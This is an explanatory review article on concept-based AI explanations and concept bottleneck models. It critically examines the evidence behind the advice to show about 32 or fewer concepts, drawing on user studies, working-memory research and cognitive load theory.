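# How many concepts should an AI explanation show? Concept-set size, learnability and human-AI team decisions

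## What is a concept-based explanation, and what should it add to a human-AI team?

A concept-based explanation explains an AI model's prediction using properties that people have names for. When an image classifier labels a photograph "Savannah sparrow", a map of the pixels that mattered most is of limited use to someone who wants to know why. An explanation that uses concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat" is easier to question, because the person can check whether the bird has those features.

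The word "concept" has no settled definition. A survey, *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024), found that researchers use it for important high-level features of the input, anything that natural language can describe, meaningful regions of an image and, in symbolic AI, logical predicates. The language-based sense is the most common, and it is the one that matters when a person has to read the explanation. In this sense, a concept is a property with a human-understandable name that a model detects or an explanation method attributes to the model. Detecting and attributing are different, and they correspond to two families of methods.

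### Explanations fitted to a finished model

The older family of methods looks for concepts inside a trained network. In network dissection, researchers try to name the network's individual units, each of which responds more strongly to some parts of an image than to others. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, did this with Broden, a collection of images they assembled with labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, they marked the image areas where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They then compared these areas with the areas labelled with each concept, dividing the overlap by the union. A unit counts as a detector if this ratio exceeds 0.04, a low threshold, and is named after the concept that matches best. A unit that responds to something Broden has no label for scores badly,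 even if its behaviour is sensible.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define a concept with example images. For "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by the activations they produce in one layer of the network. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector. For a class such as "zebra", the method reports the fraction of zebra images for which a small step along this vector raises the network's zebra score.

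Both methods leave the network unchanged, which is convenient for anyone with a working model but limits what the explanation can do. Even if some direction in the network tracks "striped" well, it is unclear how to change only that concept, so it is hard to test whether the prediction depends on it.

### Concept bottleneck models

That last objection comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, who put the concepts into the model itself. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) makes its prediction in two steps:

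$$y = f(g(x))$$

Here $x$ is the input, $g$ turns it into a list of concept values, and $f$ turns that list into the label $y$. The second step has no access to the image except through the concepts. In many CBMs $f$ is a simple weighted sum, so anyone can read off how much each concept counts. (The concept values can still carry information about the label that their names do not express, a problem known as information leakage.)

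Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 CBM papers in *What's in the Bottle?* and still defined CBMs by the same basic structure. Early CBMs needed people to annotate every concept in the training data, but many recent ones get their concepts from language models and vision-language models. The two families have also begun to merge. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) extract concepts from an already trained network, have a multimodal language model name them, and train a CBM on the named concepts.

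Because $f$ takes only the concept values as input, a user can overwrite one of them and the model recomputes its label without retraining. This is called an intervention. It changes a value inside the model and does not predict what would happen if the bird itself were different. Koh and colleagues simulated the user with an oracle that always supplied the true value. On knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in grading arthritis from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Real users make mistakes, and Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because they assume that nobody misidentifies a concept.

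### One sparrow, by hand

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked people to tell Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows with the help of a CBM that used six concepts. To show the arithmetic, this example uses four of them with made-up weights. A positive total means Savannah and a negative total means Le Conte's.

Suppose the photograph shows a Savannah sparrow with a striped chest, a white throat and a warm-coloured eyebrow, and the model misses the stripes.

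| Concept | Weight | Detected? | Contribution | After intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | +2.0 | no (wrong) | 0 | +2.0 |
| White throat | +1.0 | yes | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −1.5 | yes | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −1.5 | no | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.5** | **+1.5** |
| **Label** | | | Le Conte's | Savannah |

If $f$ is a logistic regression, the correction raises the model's probability for Savannah from about 38% to about 82%. De Santis and colleagues show a similar case in a real model. Their CBM wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" in a skin-lesion image and then misclassified the lesion as basal cell carcinoma. Setting that one concept to zero gave the correct diagnosis.

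A flipped label is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, though, because the user can reach the right answer by adding a second mistake to the model's. Suppose the user, like the model, overlooks the stripes, but also wrongly decides that the eyebrow is not warm-coloured and switches that concept off. The total becomes +1.0 and the label is again Savannah.

### What "number of concepts" can mean

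The sparrow model has four concepts however you count them. In larger systems, "the number of concepts" can mean at least three quantities, which can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

The concept vocabulary is the full set of concepts a model or explanation method can draw on. Broden has 1,197 concepts. The standard bird dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), has 312 attributes, which Koh and colleagues reduced to 112. Because individual crowdworkers' labels were unreliable, they took a majority vote within each species, then kept the attributes present in at least ten species. The figure of 112 that recurs in this literature therefore came from data cleaning and was not chosen with readers in mind. Recent vocabularies vary widely in size. De Santis and colleagues ended up with 73 concepts for skin lesions, 278 for CUB and 2,648 for the thousand everyday categories of ImageNet.

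A smaller number is the count of concepts that carry weight for a given class. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, called its average the number of effective concepts (NEC):

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{W_{ij}\neq 0\}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $k$ the size of the vocabulary and $W_{ij}$ the weight of concept $j$ for class $i$. They tested models at an NEC of 5, on the ground that a user can inspect five concepts without much effort. De Santis and colleagues object that with few classes this squeezes the vocabulary as well. Three classes at an NEC of 5 leave room for at most 15 concepts in the whole model, yet one class may need many: a peeled pineapple and a pineapple in a field have little in common visually. They count per decision instead, asking how many concepts, taken from the largest contribution down, it takes to cover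 some fixed share (usually 95%) of the total.

The displayed concepts are the ones a user sees for one prediction. The interface designer chooses how many to show, and the model may use many more. When Srivastava and colleagues cut one earlier concept bottleneck model down to its five largest weights per bird species, 49% of its predictions changed, so a top-five list would have been a poor guide to how that model made its predictions.

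Showing only the largest contributions can also hide the model's mistakes. For the sparrow, a screen with the top two would list the eyebrow and the throat but omit the striped chest, which contributes zero because the model missed it. The user would then not see the error that needs correcting. How much this matters depends on the design. Bogani and colleagues displayed all six concepts, blue if detected and grey if not, and some CBMs give an absent concept a contribution of its own.

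### What the team needs from the explanation

Showing people a model's concepts is meant to help them notice when the model is wrong. Bogani and colleagues gave different groups of participants no help, the model's label alone, the label with its concepts, or the label with concepts they could change. The benefit of the concepts is how much better the last two groups do than the label-only group, because a comparison with unaided people would also include the benefit of the label.

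The simplest measure is team accuracy, the share of final decisions a person gets right with the AI's help. It does not show how the person reached those decisions, so researchers also measure reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes appropriate reliance as distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

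*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) describes forward simulation as a task in which people receive an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) also used a variant called counterfactual simulation, in which people predict what the model would output if the input changed. These tests have to hide the answer so that participants can't copy it. For this reason, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) withheld the AI's classification on all 20 test trials. In a decision study, by contrast, people see the AI's advice and have to judge it.

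A person can easily do well at one and badly at the other. For example, two people might each classify ten sparrows with an AI that is right about seven of them, and also take a ten-item forward simulation test.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the AI's output | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Follows the AI when it is right | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Overrides the AI when it is wrong | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
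| Team accuracy | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Ana has worked out that the model answers "Le Conte's" whenever it detects a warm eyebrow and no stripes. She can now predict its output almost perfectly, but that doesn't help her see whether the stripes are there. She would have scored seven, more than she did, by accepting every answer unread. Ben understands the model less clearly than Ana but is better at identifying birds.

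*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found a milder version of this gap in experiments where people judged the fat content of meals from photographs. Some explanations listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, which is close to a list of concepts, and others showed four similar plates. When people had to predict the AI's answer, they were 64% accurate with either kind. A separate group made the decisions themselves. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar plates and 48% with the ingredient list, yet they preferred and trusted the ingredient list more. The study covered only one simulated AI and one low-stakes task, but it gives reason to doubt that people's ability to predict an AI, or their preference for an explanation, shows how well they will decide with it.

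Reliance scores can also mislead. If a person would have answered "Savannah" anyway, their agreement with an AI that says "Savannah" does not show that they weighed its advice. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore record the person's own answer first and focus on cases where the AI's answer differs. An overall score can also hide how people respond when the AI is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the study found no sign that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

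### Four ways for an explanation to be good or bad

An explanation can fail to serve the team in four ways, and fixing one problem can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

The detection may be wrong, as with the missed stripes. On CUB, Koh and colleagues' models got about 3% of concept values wrong, which over 112 concepts is three to four errors per photograph.

The concepts may be unclear. CUB's annotators could disagree about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. "Operational tone", one of the concepts Bogani and colleagues used for spotting fraudulent emails, is more open to disagreement than a striped chest. A user who cannot tell whether a concept is present cannot catch the model's mistake about it.

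The explanation may be incomplete, meaning its concepts do not account for the model's behaviour, or it may be too long. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an explanation of the label "bedroom" with 37 concepts, from "bed" at +4.2 to "spotlight" and "flower" at −0.1 each.

The advice to show only a few, easily learnable concepts comes largely from Ramaswamy and colleagues, who suggested a maximum of 32. It concerns the clarity and length of an explanation. "Learnable" is ambiguous, however, because they measured how well a machine could learn each concept and noted that people may find the same concepts hard to identify. A short list of clear concepts can still contain false detections, and any concept that a designer removes to shorten the list may be one that the model used.

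## Where does the advice to show few concepts come from?

Ramaswamy and colleagues open with a "bedroom" explanation that has 37 weighted concepts. The score for "bedroom" is the sum of the weights of the concepts that appear in the photograph. A bed adds 4.2 and sky, oddly, adds 1.3, while a coffee table subtracts 1.5 and a sofa subtracts 1.3. Most of the concepts matter little, since 23 of the 37 weights are between −0.5 and 0.5 and together make up less than a third of the total. For a room with a bed, a window, a cushion and a curtain, the sum is 4.2 + 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 5.1, so a reader who noticed only the bed would have most of the score.

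Ramaswamy and colleagues doubted that people could reason with explanations like this, noting that network dissection used all 1,197 Broden concepts, another method used 660 of them, and the original bird CBM used 112. They ran a user study to find out how many concepts people can handle. To their knowledge, it was the first of its kind for image classifiers. The recommended maximum of 32 comes from that study, while the advice about learnable concepts comes from their separate tests on machines.

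### What the participants did

They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each person one kind of explanation. Three groups worked with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group saw ten example photographs for each candidate scene instead of concepts. Participants rated their experience with machine learning at 2.5 out of 5 on average, between having heard of it and knowing the basics. The study adapted *HIVE* (2021), a framework that several of the same researchers had built for testing visual explanations on people.

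People in the concept groups looked at a photograph and ticked every listed concept they could see in it. They also saw the formulas for scoring four scenes, which were labelled with letters instead of names. The model had predicted one of these scenes. The software recalculated all four scores after each tick, and the participant then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted.

In the instructions' worked example, the formula for "golf course" starts from a constant of 3.71 and adds 2.61 for grass, 1.85 for sky and 1.03 for a person. It subtracts 1.94 for a building, 1.75 for a wall and 0.87 for a road. A photograph with only grass and sky scores 3.71 + 2.61 + 1.85 = 8.17. A photograph with a building, sky, a person and a road scores 3.78 for "golf course" but 5.83 for "street", so "street" is the better guess.

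Ramaswamy and colleagues made lists of different lengths by fitting a weighted sum of concepts to the model's predictions, with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. A stronger penalty leaves fewer concepts. The counts of 8, 16 and 32 are the lengths of the checklist that all four scenes share. The formula for one scene can be shorter. For example, on one screen with 32 concepts to tick, the formula for Scene D has about 20 terms.

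The photographs showed either homes and hotels or shops, markets and towns. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept only those where the explanation, given the correct concepts, pointed to the scene the model had predicted. Anyone who ticked every box correctly would therefore have got every photograph right. Random guessing would have got a quarter of them right.

Most participants saw ten photographs. The researchers found this "too long and overwhelming" with 32 concepts, so they showed each person in that group five photographs and doubled the group to 50 people. Every group therefore produced 250 answers.

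### What they found

In this study, recall is the share of concepts the person ticked out of the listed concepts present in a photograph. The ± figures are standard deviations.

| Explanation | People and photographs | Recall | Median time per photograph | Accuracy in predicting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 people, 10 each | 71.7% ± 27.7 | 17.4 s | 64.8% ± 23.9 |
| 16 concepts | 25 people, 10 each | 61.0% ± 28.5 | 27.5 s | 63.2% ± 26.9 |
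| 32 concepts | 50 people, 5 each | 56.8% ± 24.9 | 46.2 s | 63.6% ± 22.2 |
| Example photographs | 25 people, 10 each | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% ± 30.2 |

With longer lists, people took more time and missed a larger share of the concepts, yet accuracy hardly changed, even though the scores depend entirely on the ticks. This is possibly because a longer list also gives people more concepts to find. If a quarter of the listed concepts are in the photograph, someone with 8 concepts has two to find and, at a rate of 71.7%, finds 1.4 on average, while someone with 32 has eight to find and, at 56.8%, finds 4.5. The extra evidence may make up for the extra misses, even if many of the added concepts have small weights.

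For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the figures in the accuracy column from the boxes people ticked, not from people's guesses. They worked out which scene scored highest given those boxes and checked whether the model had predicted that scene. The example group had no boxes to tick, so its figure must come from people's own choices. The 8-concept group's 4.8-point lead over the example group therefore compares a calculation with a human judgement. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that concepts offered "little to no advantage" over examples, which is a finding about concept explanations of any length.

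After the photographs, everyone saw explanations of the scene "embassy" at different lengths and chose the length they preferred. A bar chart showed them that longer explanations matched the model's prediction more often. In total, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts (28%, 33% and 21% respectively). Another 6% chose 64, which leaves 12% for the shortest option, 4 concepts. One person explained that 32 was "a lot" and 16 "adequate", while another wanted 32 because it was the most correct.

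### How precise the figures are

Groups of 25 people are small, and the standard deviations are large. The standard error shows how much a difference between two groups could vary just because different people happened to take part:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}$$

where $s$ is a group's standard deviation and $n$ the number of people in it. This formula is only right if the deviations describe differences between people, and Ramaswamy and colleagues do not say in their supplement what they took them over. In *HIVE* the deviations do describe differences between individual participants, so that is the most likely reading. For accuracy, they can't describe single answers. An answer is either right or wrong, and with 64.8% right the deviation would be about 48 points, twice the published 23.9.

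On that reading, the differences come out as follows, in percentage points. The last column extends about two standard errors either way.

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 8 minus 16 concepts | 10.7 | 7.9 | −5 to 26 |
| Recall, 16 minus 32 concepts | 4.2 | 6.7 | −9 to 17 |
| Recall, 8 minus 32 concepts | 14.9 | 6.6 | 2 to 28 |
| Accuracy, 8 minus 16 concepts | 1.6 | 7.2 | −13 to 16 |
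| Accuracy, 8 minus 32 concepts | 1.2 | 5.7 | −10 to 12 |
| Accuracy, 8 concepts minus examples | 4.8 | 7.7 | −10 to 20 |

The drop in recall from 8 to 32 concepts is probably real, though it could be anything from trivial to very large. If the standard deviations for recall describe single photographs, which is possible because recall on one photograph is already a percentage, the drop is about six standard errors, or somewhat fewer after allowing for each person's repeated answers. Accuracy stayed flat, but a study of this size could easily have missed a 12-point drop or a 10-point rise between 8 and 32 concepts.

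### Does anything happen at 32?

In their abstract, Ramaswamy and colleagues describe 32 concepts as an upper bound beyond which explanations become much less useful in practice. Showing this would require evidence that people do worse with more than 32 concepts, but no group worked with that many. The only evidence about longer lists is that few people chose 64 in the preference question, and nobody had worked with 64 concepts before answering it.

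The results up to 32 concepts don't suggest that people were nearing a limit either. Recall fell by 10.7 points when the list grew from 8 to 16 concepts, and by only 4.2 more when it grew from 16 to 32. Time per photograph was roughly 8 seconds plus 1.2 seconds for each concept. If people were becoming overwhelmed near 32, one might expect recall to fall faster there, or the time per concept to change sharply as people gave up or got confused. But with only three list lengths and so much noise, it's hard to rule out a bend in either curve.

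The preferences could equally support other cut-offs, such as a maximum of 16 concepts, since 73% of people chose 16 or fewer. The answers also depend on the bar chart. One participant chose 16 because the gain in correctness beyond that seemed small, but might have chosen 32 or 64 for a model that needs more concepts to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues expected that developers looking for faults in a model might accept longer explanations than ordinary users.

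The numbers also measure different things. The 1,197, 660 and 112 concepts of earlier methods are vocabulary sizes, while 32 is the length of a list on a screen. Network dissection, for instance, shows the reader only one name per unit. Comparing "hundreds or even thousands" with 32 makes existing explanations sound further from the limit than many of them are.

### What the task can and cannot tell us

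The length of the list may not have caused the drop in recall, because longer lists also contain different concepts. The practice screen, with 11 concepts, includes walls, sky, trees and people. The 32-concept screen adds an ashcan, a bucket, a pedestal and a trade name, which most people would find harder to spot in a street scene at any list length. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not publish a comparison of recall for the same few concepts in a short list and a long one, which would separate the two effects.

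The 32-concept group also saw half as many photographs as the others, from only one of the two kinds of scene, so its members had fewer chances to practise. Going by the median times, they still took nearly four minutes to get through five photographs, while the 8-concept group took about three minutes for ten.

A more serious problem for the claim that long explanations overload people is that the software did the arithmetic. Participants only had to look for objects and tick boxes. They didn't have to remember weights, add them up or keep four scenes in mind. In a finished product, the system would usually have detected the concepts already, and the reader would have to make sense of them instead. That reader may skim the list, look only at the largest weights or ignore the list, and none of this takes 1.2 seconds per concept.

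The choice of photographs probably favoured the short lists. An explanation with few concepts matches the model less often, as participants could see in the bar chart. But all groups saw the same photographs, and Ramaswamy and colleagues had left out those where the explanation failed to match. The accuracy figures therefore could not reflect the main advantage of a longer explanation, which is that it matches the model in more cases.

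The study is more informative about interfaces in which people check every concept themselves, as they can when intervening on a CBM. Koh and colleagues simulated a user who was always right, but the study's Mechanical Turk participants missed 28% of the concepts present when given a list of 8, and 43% when given a list of 32. People might do better when the model has already filled in its answers, or they might just accept them, and these data don't show which.

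The study did not measure decisions. Participants never had to judge what the scene was, or whether the model was right about it. *HIVE* includes such a task. Participants see four possible predictions for a bird photograph, each with an explanation, and pick the one they think is correct. When the model had been wrong, people looking at heatmaps picked the correct species 26% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. On the same kind of photograph, they identified the model's own prediction 54% of the time. Heatmaps are not concept lists, but this gap is a good reason not to treat the 64.8%, 63.2% and 63.6% as estimates of how well a person and a model would decide together.

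### How the number spread

Later papers stated the recommendation more firmly, starting with the researchers' own next paper. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that lets a developer trade an explanation's accuracy against how easy it is to understand. It cites the user study for the claim that people can realistically reason with only a small number of concepts, typically 16 or 32, and sets its own limit at 16. The study had found that most people preferred lists of up to 32 concepts, but not that they were unable to reason with more.

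Three years later, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, repeated 32 as a strict upper bound and described up to eight concepts as optimal for human accuracy. If they meant accuracy in predicting the model, the 8-concept group led by 1.2 to 1.6 points, about a fifth of a standard error. If they meant recall, the 8-concept group did best, but eight was also the shortest list tested, so the best number could be lower.

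Other researchers chose limits far from 32. In *Clarity* (2026), for example, participants saw a model's most active concepts, coloured green or red for their effect on the prediction, and used only these to judge whether the model was right.

| Work | Limit | What the limit applies to | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues in *UFO* | 16 | Concepts the method may select | People can reason with only about 16 or 32 |
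| Srivastava and colleagues | 5 | Average number with weight per class | A user can inspect five without much effort |
| Bogani and colleagues | 6 | The model's whole vocabulary | Lower cognitive load |
| *Clarity* | 70 | Concepts shown for one prediction | To avoid overwhelming users |

The largest of these limits is 14 times the smallest, though the reasons given for them are similar. Part of the spread arises because the limits count different things. Six concepts in the entire model is a much tighter restriction than an average of five per class in a model with 200 classes. But the 70 in *Clarity* counts displayed concepts, as the 32 did, and it exceeds even the longest option offered to people in 2023, which only 6% chose. Researchers evidently agree that users should not be overwhelmed but disagree widely about how many concepts would overwhelm them.

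Bogani and colleagues made a more modest claim than the others when they cited the 2023 study, saying that people may see CBMs with many concepts as impractical. This fits the preference data well, but it does not by itself support a limit as low as six, since no group in that study worked with fewer than eight concepts and only 12% of people preferred four. Six was a reasonable choice for an experiment that had to control many things at once, but because all their models used six concepts, their results can't show whether four or twelve would have worked better.

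Surveys present the advice as a general principle, without a specific number. In their survey, Knab and colleagues wrote that a CBM needs a concept set that is sufficient for the task and "small enough for users to meaningfully inspect and understand". They called sparsity, meaning that only a few concepts are active or carry weight, essential for interpretability, arguing that people find predictions based on many concepts hard to interpret, but they offered no experiment to support this. They also noted that user studies of CBMs are scarce, and that existing ones often test whether concept names mean something to people instead of whether people can use the explanations to make decisions. The principle may well be right, but its frequent repetition adds little to the evidence from 2023.

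*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) also recommends short explanations, but it bases the advice on the limits of human working memory rather than on that study. It compared methods that discover their own concepts inside a model, and it suggests a way to choose the number of concepts without a user study. As the number grew, several methods barely improved in how well they reproduced the model's behaviour, or got worse. Two others improved steadily and then levelled off, and that point is a natural place to stop. It depends on the model and the method, so it could be well below or well above 32 concepts, and it doesn't measure whether a reader will cope with the list. The argument about readers depends on how much working memory can hold and whether reading an explanation fills it.

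## Why would more concepts overload a reader?

The usual argument is that people can think about only a few things at once. *Selective Concept Models* (Barker, Collins and colleagues, 2023) opens by arguing that people can reason about a limited number of concepts when they make a decision, while concept models typically involve dozens. It cites psychology papers from 1956 to 2001 in support and introduces a model that can predict from a smaller selection of concepts.

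Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Working memory, the mental workspace where people keep and handle information for a short time, is small.
2. To use an explanation, a reader has to hold its concepts in working memory.
3. When there are too many, the reader skips some, misreads others or gives up and accepts the AI's answer.
4. So readers make better use of an explanation that has fewer concepts.

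Most psychologists would accept that working memory is small, though they disagree about how to describe the limit. The other steps are less certain. Whether an explanation fills working memory depends on how its concepts combine and who is reading, and there is little direct evidence on what overloaded readers do. The conclusion also depends on the unlisted assumption that the dropped concepts were worth less than the trouble they caused.

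### How small is working memory?

The number seven comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), which reviews several limits that fall near it. Listeners identifying tones by pitch start to confuse them when there are more than about six. When dots flash on a screen, people can report the number without error up to five or six. People can repeat a list of about seven items after hearing it once, although this varies from about nine binary digits to about five random one-syllable words. Miller warned against treating these as a single limit and suspected that the recurring sevens were only a coincidence.

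Memory span is the most relevant of these for a list of concepts. It depends on the number of chunks, or units the person already knows, and hardly at all on how much information each chunk contains. In Miller's example, nobody could recall a sequence of 18 binary digits after one presentation. Someone who has learned to read the digits in threes, with a name for each triplet, has only six things to remember. The experimenter Sidney Smith drilled himself in such schemes until he could repeat about 40 binary digits.

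Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that seven overstates the limit because people in ordinary memory tests can group and rehearse the items. When experimenters prevent this, for example by making people repeat one word while the items appear, the limit is three to five chunks. *The Magical Mystery Four* gives the same range for young adults. Cowan also lists seven competing views, including one that every task has its own limit and no general figure exists.

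It is hard to say what counts as a chunk in a concept explanation. In Cowan's example, the letters "fbicbsibmirs" are four chunks for anyone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS, and up to twelve for anyone who doesn't. Similarly, an experienced birdwatcher may see a striped chest and a white throat as one familiar pattern, while a beginner must process them as two separate facts.

Designers can do some of the grouping themselves. Barker and colleagues kept the 112 yes/no bird attributes that Koh and colleagues had used but grouped them into 28 concepts, each with several possible values. For instance, "blue wings" became one value of "wing colour". They thought these groups were closer to what a person would call a concept.

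In visual memory experiments from 1997, people could retain only about four colours or orientations at a time. Yet they remembered four objects just as well when each object combined four features, for 16 features in total. The concepts in the sparrow explanation all describe one bird, so counting each as a separate item may overstate the load. However, the experiments used simple objects, and the result may not extend to something as complex as a sparrow's plumage.

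None of these figures implies a maximum of 32 concepts. Applied directly to displayed concepts, they would give a maximum of about four to seven, so even the eight-concept list, the shortest in the user study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, would be too long. A reader could fit 32 concepts into four chunks only by grouping them in eights, which would be hard for someone new to the list.

### Does the reader have to hold the whole list?

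Cowan's limit applies to items that people can no longer see. He excludes experiments where the display stays visible while people answer, because they can report the items they hold in memory and then look back for more. A list of concepts on a screen is like these excluded experiments because it stays visible too. The reader can check "striped chest" against the photograph and then move on to "white throat".

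*Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) draws a similar distinction in teaching. Students can go back to a written text with pictures, but they have to remember what was said in a spoken explanation or a video. The case for a short list is therefore stronger when a voice assistant reads the concepts aloud than when they stay on the screen.

A reader still has to combine the concepts, which can be difficult even when all of them are visible. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed measuring a task's load by the number of interacting variables a person must consider together at its hardest step. By this measure, a long task such as counting peas in a box can be easy.

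Halford and colleagues use choosing a restaurant as an example of interaction. How much you spend depends on how much money you have. The importance of the occasion also matters, but perhaps more when you have plenty of money. Hunger may make you extravagant, but only if you are not really poor, so you can't determine its effect without knowing about the money. The three factors and the choice itself make four related variables, which is roughly where Halford and colleagues put the limit. Beyond it, people break the problem into steps or merge several variables into one, and merging hides how those variables relate to each other.

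Halford later tested the limit with other colleagues in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They asked 30 academic staff and graduate students, who were used to reading this kind of data, to complete verbal descriptions of bar charts. The charts showed invented results on everyday topics. One description was about how much more people like fresh cakes than frozen ones, and how this difference changes from chocolate cake to carrot cake. Further variables could change the difference again.

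The researchers tried to keep the amount of material constant. For example, they compared two separate two-way interactions with a single three-way interaction that also used eight bars. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Participants could refer to the charts, so a visible display does not remove this limit.

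Many CBMs use a weighted sum, though, in which the concepts don't interact. With the made-up sparrow weights from earlier, a striped chest brings the total to +2.0, a white throat raises it to +3.0 and a warm-coloured eyebrow brings it back down to +1.5. At each step the reader needs only the running total and the next weight. A list of 20 concepts takes longer to add up than a list of four, but no single step is harder.

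In a model where concepts interact, stripes might favour Savannah only if the throat is white, and a white throat might count only if the eyebrow is not warm-coloured. If four yes/no concepts can interact in any way, each of the 16 combinations may need its own answer, whereas the weighted sum needs only four weights.

The model that Barker and colleagues built reaches its best accuracy on birds with 6 of the 28 concepts, but it combines them with a neural network that has two hidden layers of 100 units each, so the effect of one concept can depend on the others. Six concepts combined this way may well be harder to reason through than a dozen in a weighted sum, and limiting the number of concepts doesn't address that difficulty.

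Weighted sums can also strain working memory when a reader considers what would happen if some detections were wrong. Someone who doubts two detections may want to know whether the label would stay the same if either or both were wrong, which requires working out several new totals and keeping them apart. Cowan notes that some tasks where people have to keep updating what they remember are difficult even with three items. Software can help, since a CBM recomputes its label after every intervention.

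### Where does the load come from?

Cognitive load theory, which Sweller and others developed in the 1980s to improve teaching, separates the difficulty of the material from the difficulty caused by its presentation. By 1998, the theory distinguished three kinds of load.

Intrinsic load comes from how complex the material is for a particular person. In a concept explanation, it would include working out what a "warm-coloured eyebrow" is and what it suggests about the species. Extraneous load comes from the presentation, such as matching a list on one side of the screen with parts of a photograph on the other. Germane load is the effort that goes into learning, such as noticing that this model often misses stripes.

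In the 1998 version of the theory, germane load added to total load. Sweller and colleagues now treat it as the share of working memory that deals with the material itself, because experiments found that total load fell when the presentation improved. If germane load had replaced extraneous load, the total would have stayed the same.

On this account, a designer who wants to reduce the load should look at the layout before deleting any concepts. Marking the striped chest on the photograph could save the reader a search without removing any information. Intrinsic load, however, changes only if the material or the learner's expertise changes, according to Sweller and colleagues. Deleting a concept that the model used simplifies the explanation, but it also changes what the reader learns about the model.

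The theory also suggests that the number of concepts alone is a poor measure of load. Sweller and colleagues call measures of complexity that ignore the person's knowledge "largely useless". Their example is the word "characteristics", which a fluent reader takes in as one unit, while someone learning to read English sees a row of squiggles. Likewise, a birdwatcher can check a sparrow's eyebrow at a glance, but a beginner may first have to learn what the eyebrow is.

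One number of concepts is unlikely to suit every reader, because teaching methods that help beginners often help less as people gain expertise, and can eventually hinder them. An expert might cope easily with a long list but gain nothing from reading about features they had already noticed.

Cognitive load theory supports the advice about concepts less strongly than it may seem to, because it is mainly about learning. Its experiments typically measure whether students do better on a later test, but a person deciding whether to accept one AI prediction may not need to remember anything afterwards. Sweller and colleagues say that the theory shares several principles with models of mental workload on the job, so some of it probably carries over. They also acknowledge that many of the early experiments did not try to compare cognitive load directly. Researchers used the theory to design a teaching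 method and counted better learning as support for the theory, but the method may have worked for other reasons.

### What does an overloaded reader do?

In *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a University of Queensland press release about the bar-chart study, Halford suggested that a worker with too many variables to consider may become unable to go on, or may switch to a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. He expected the problem to be worst under time pressure and in unusual situations. One participant said, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

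This is a plausible account from someone who had studied such limits for years, but it is a remark about workplaces, and the experiment did not measure it. The participants had no AI to rely on, so the study cannot show whether overloaded people defer to one. Their confidence did fall as the problems became more complex. People who notice that they are lost might defer to the AI, or they might look again if they have time.

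Skipping, misreading and deferring would also affect decisions quite differently. Skipping can be harmless, as with the many small weights in the "bedroom" explanation. Misreading is more dangerous if it leads a person to override a correct answer. Deferring does no harm when the AI is right, so with a good AI, a reader who gives up and accepts every answer could easily do better than one who struggles through the list and overrides good advice.

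People might defer to an AI with a long explanation for reasons other than overload, such as that a long list may look thorough. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, cite medical studies where more complete explanations increased trust, and another where they led to over-reliance. Neither result shows that readers were overloaded. In their own survey, laypeople rated explanations of AI decisions in written scenarios, such as a refused loan. Some explanations gave all the causes and others only a minimal few. How much people valued each kind depended on the person and the situation, which fits the view that load varies between readers. But participants only rated the explanations and did not have to catch an AI's mistakes.

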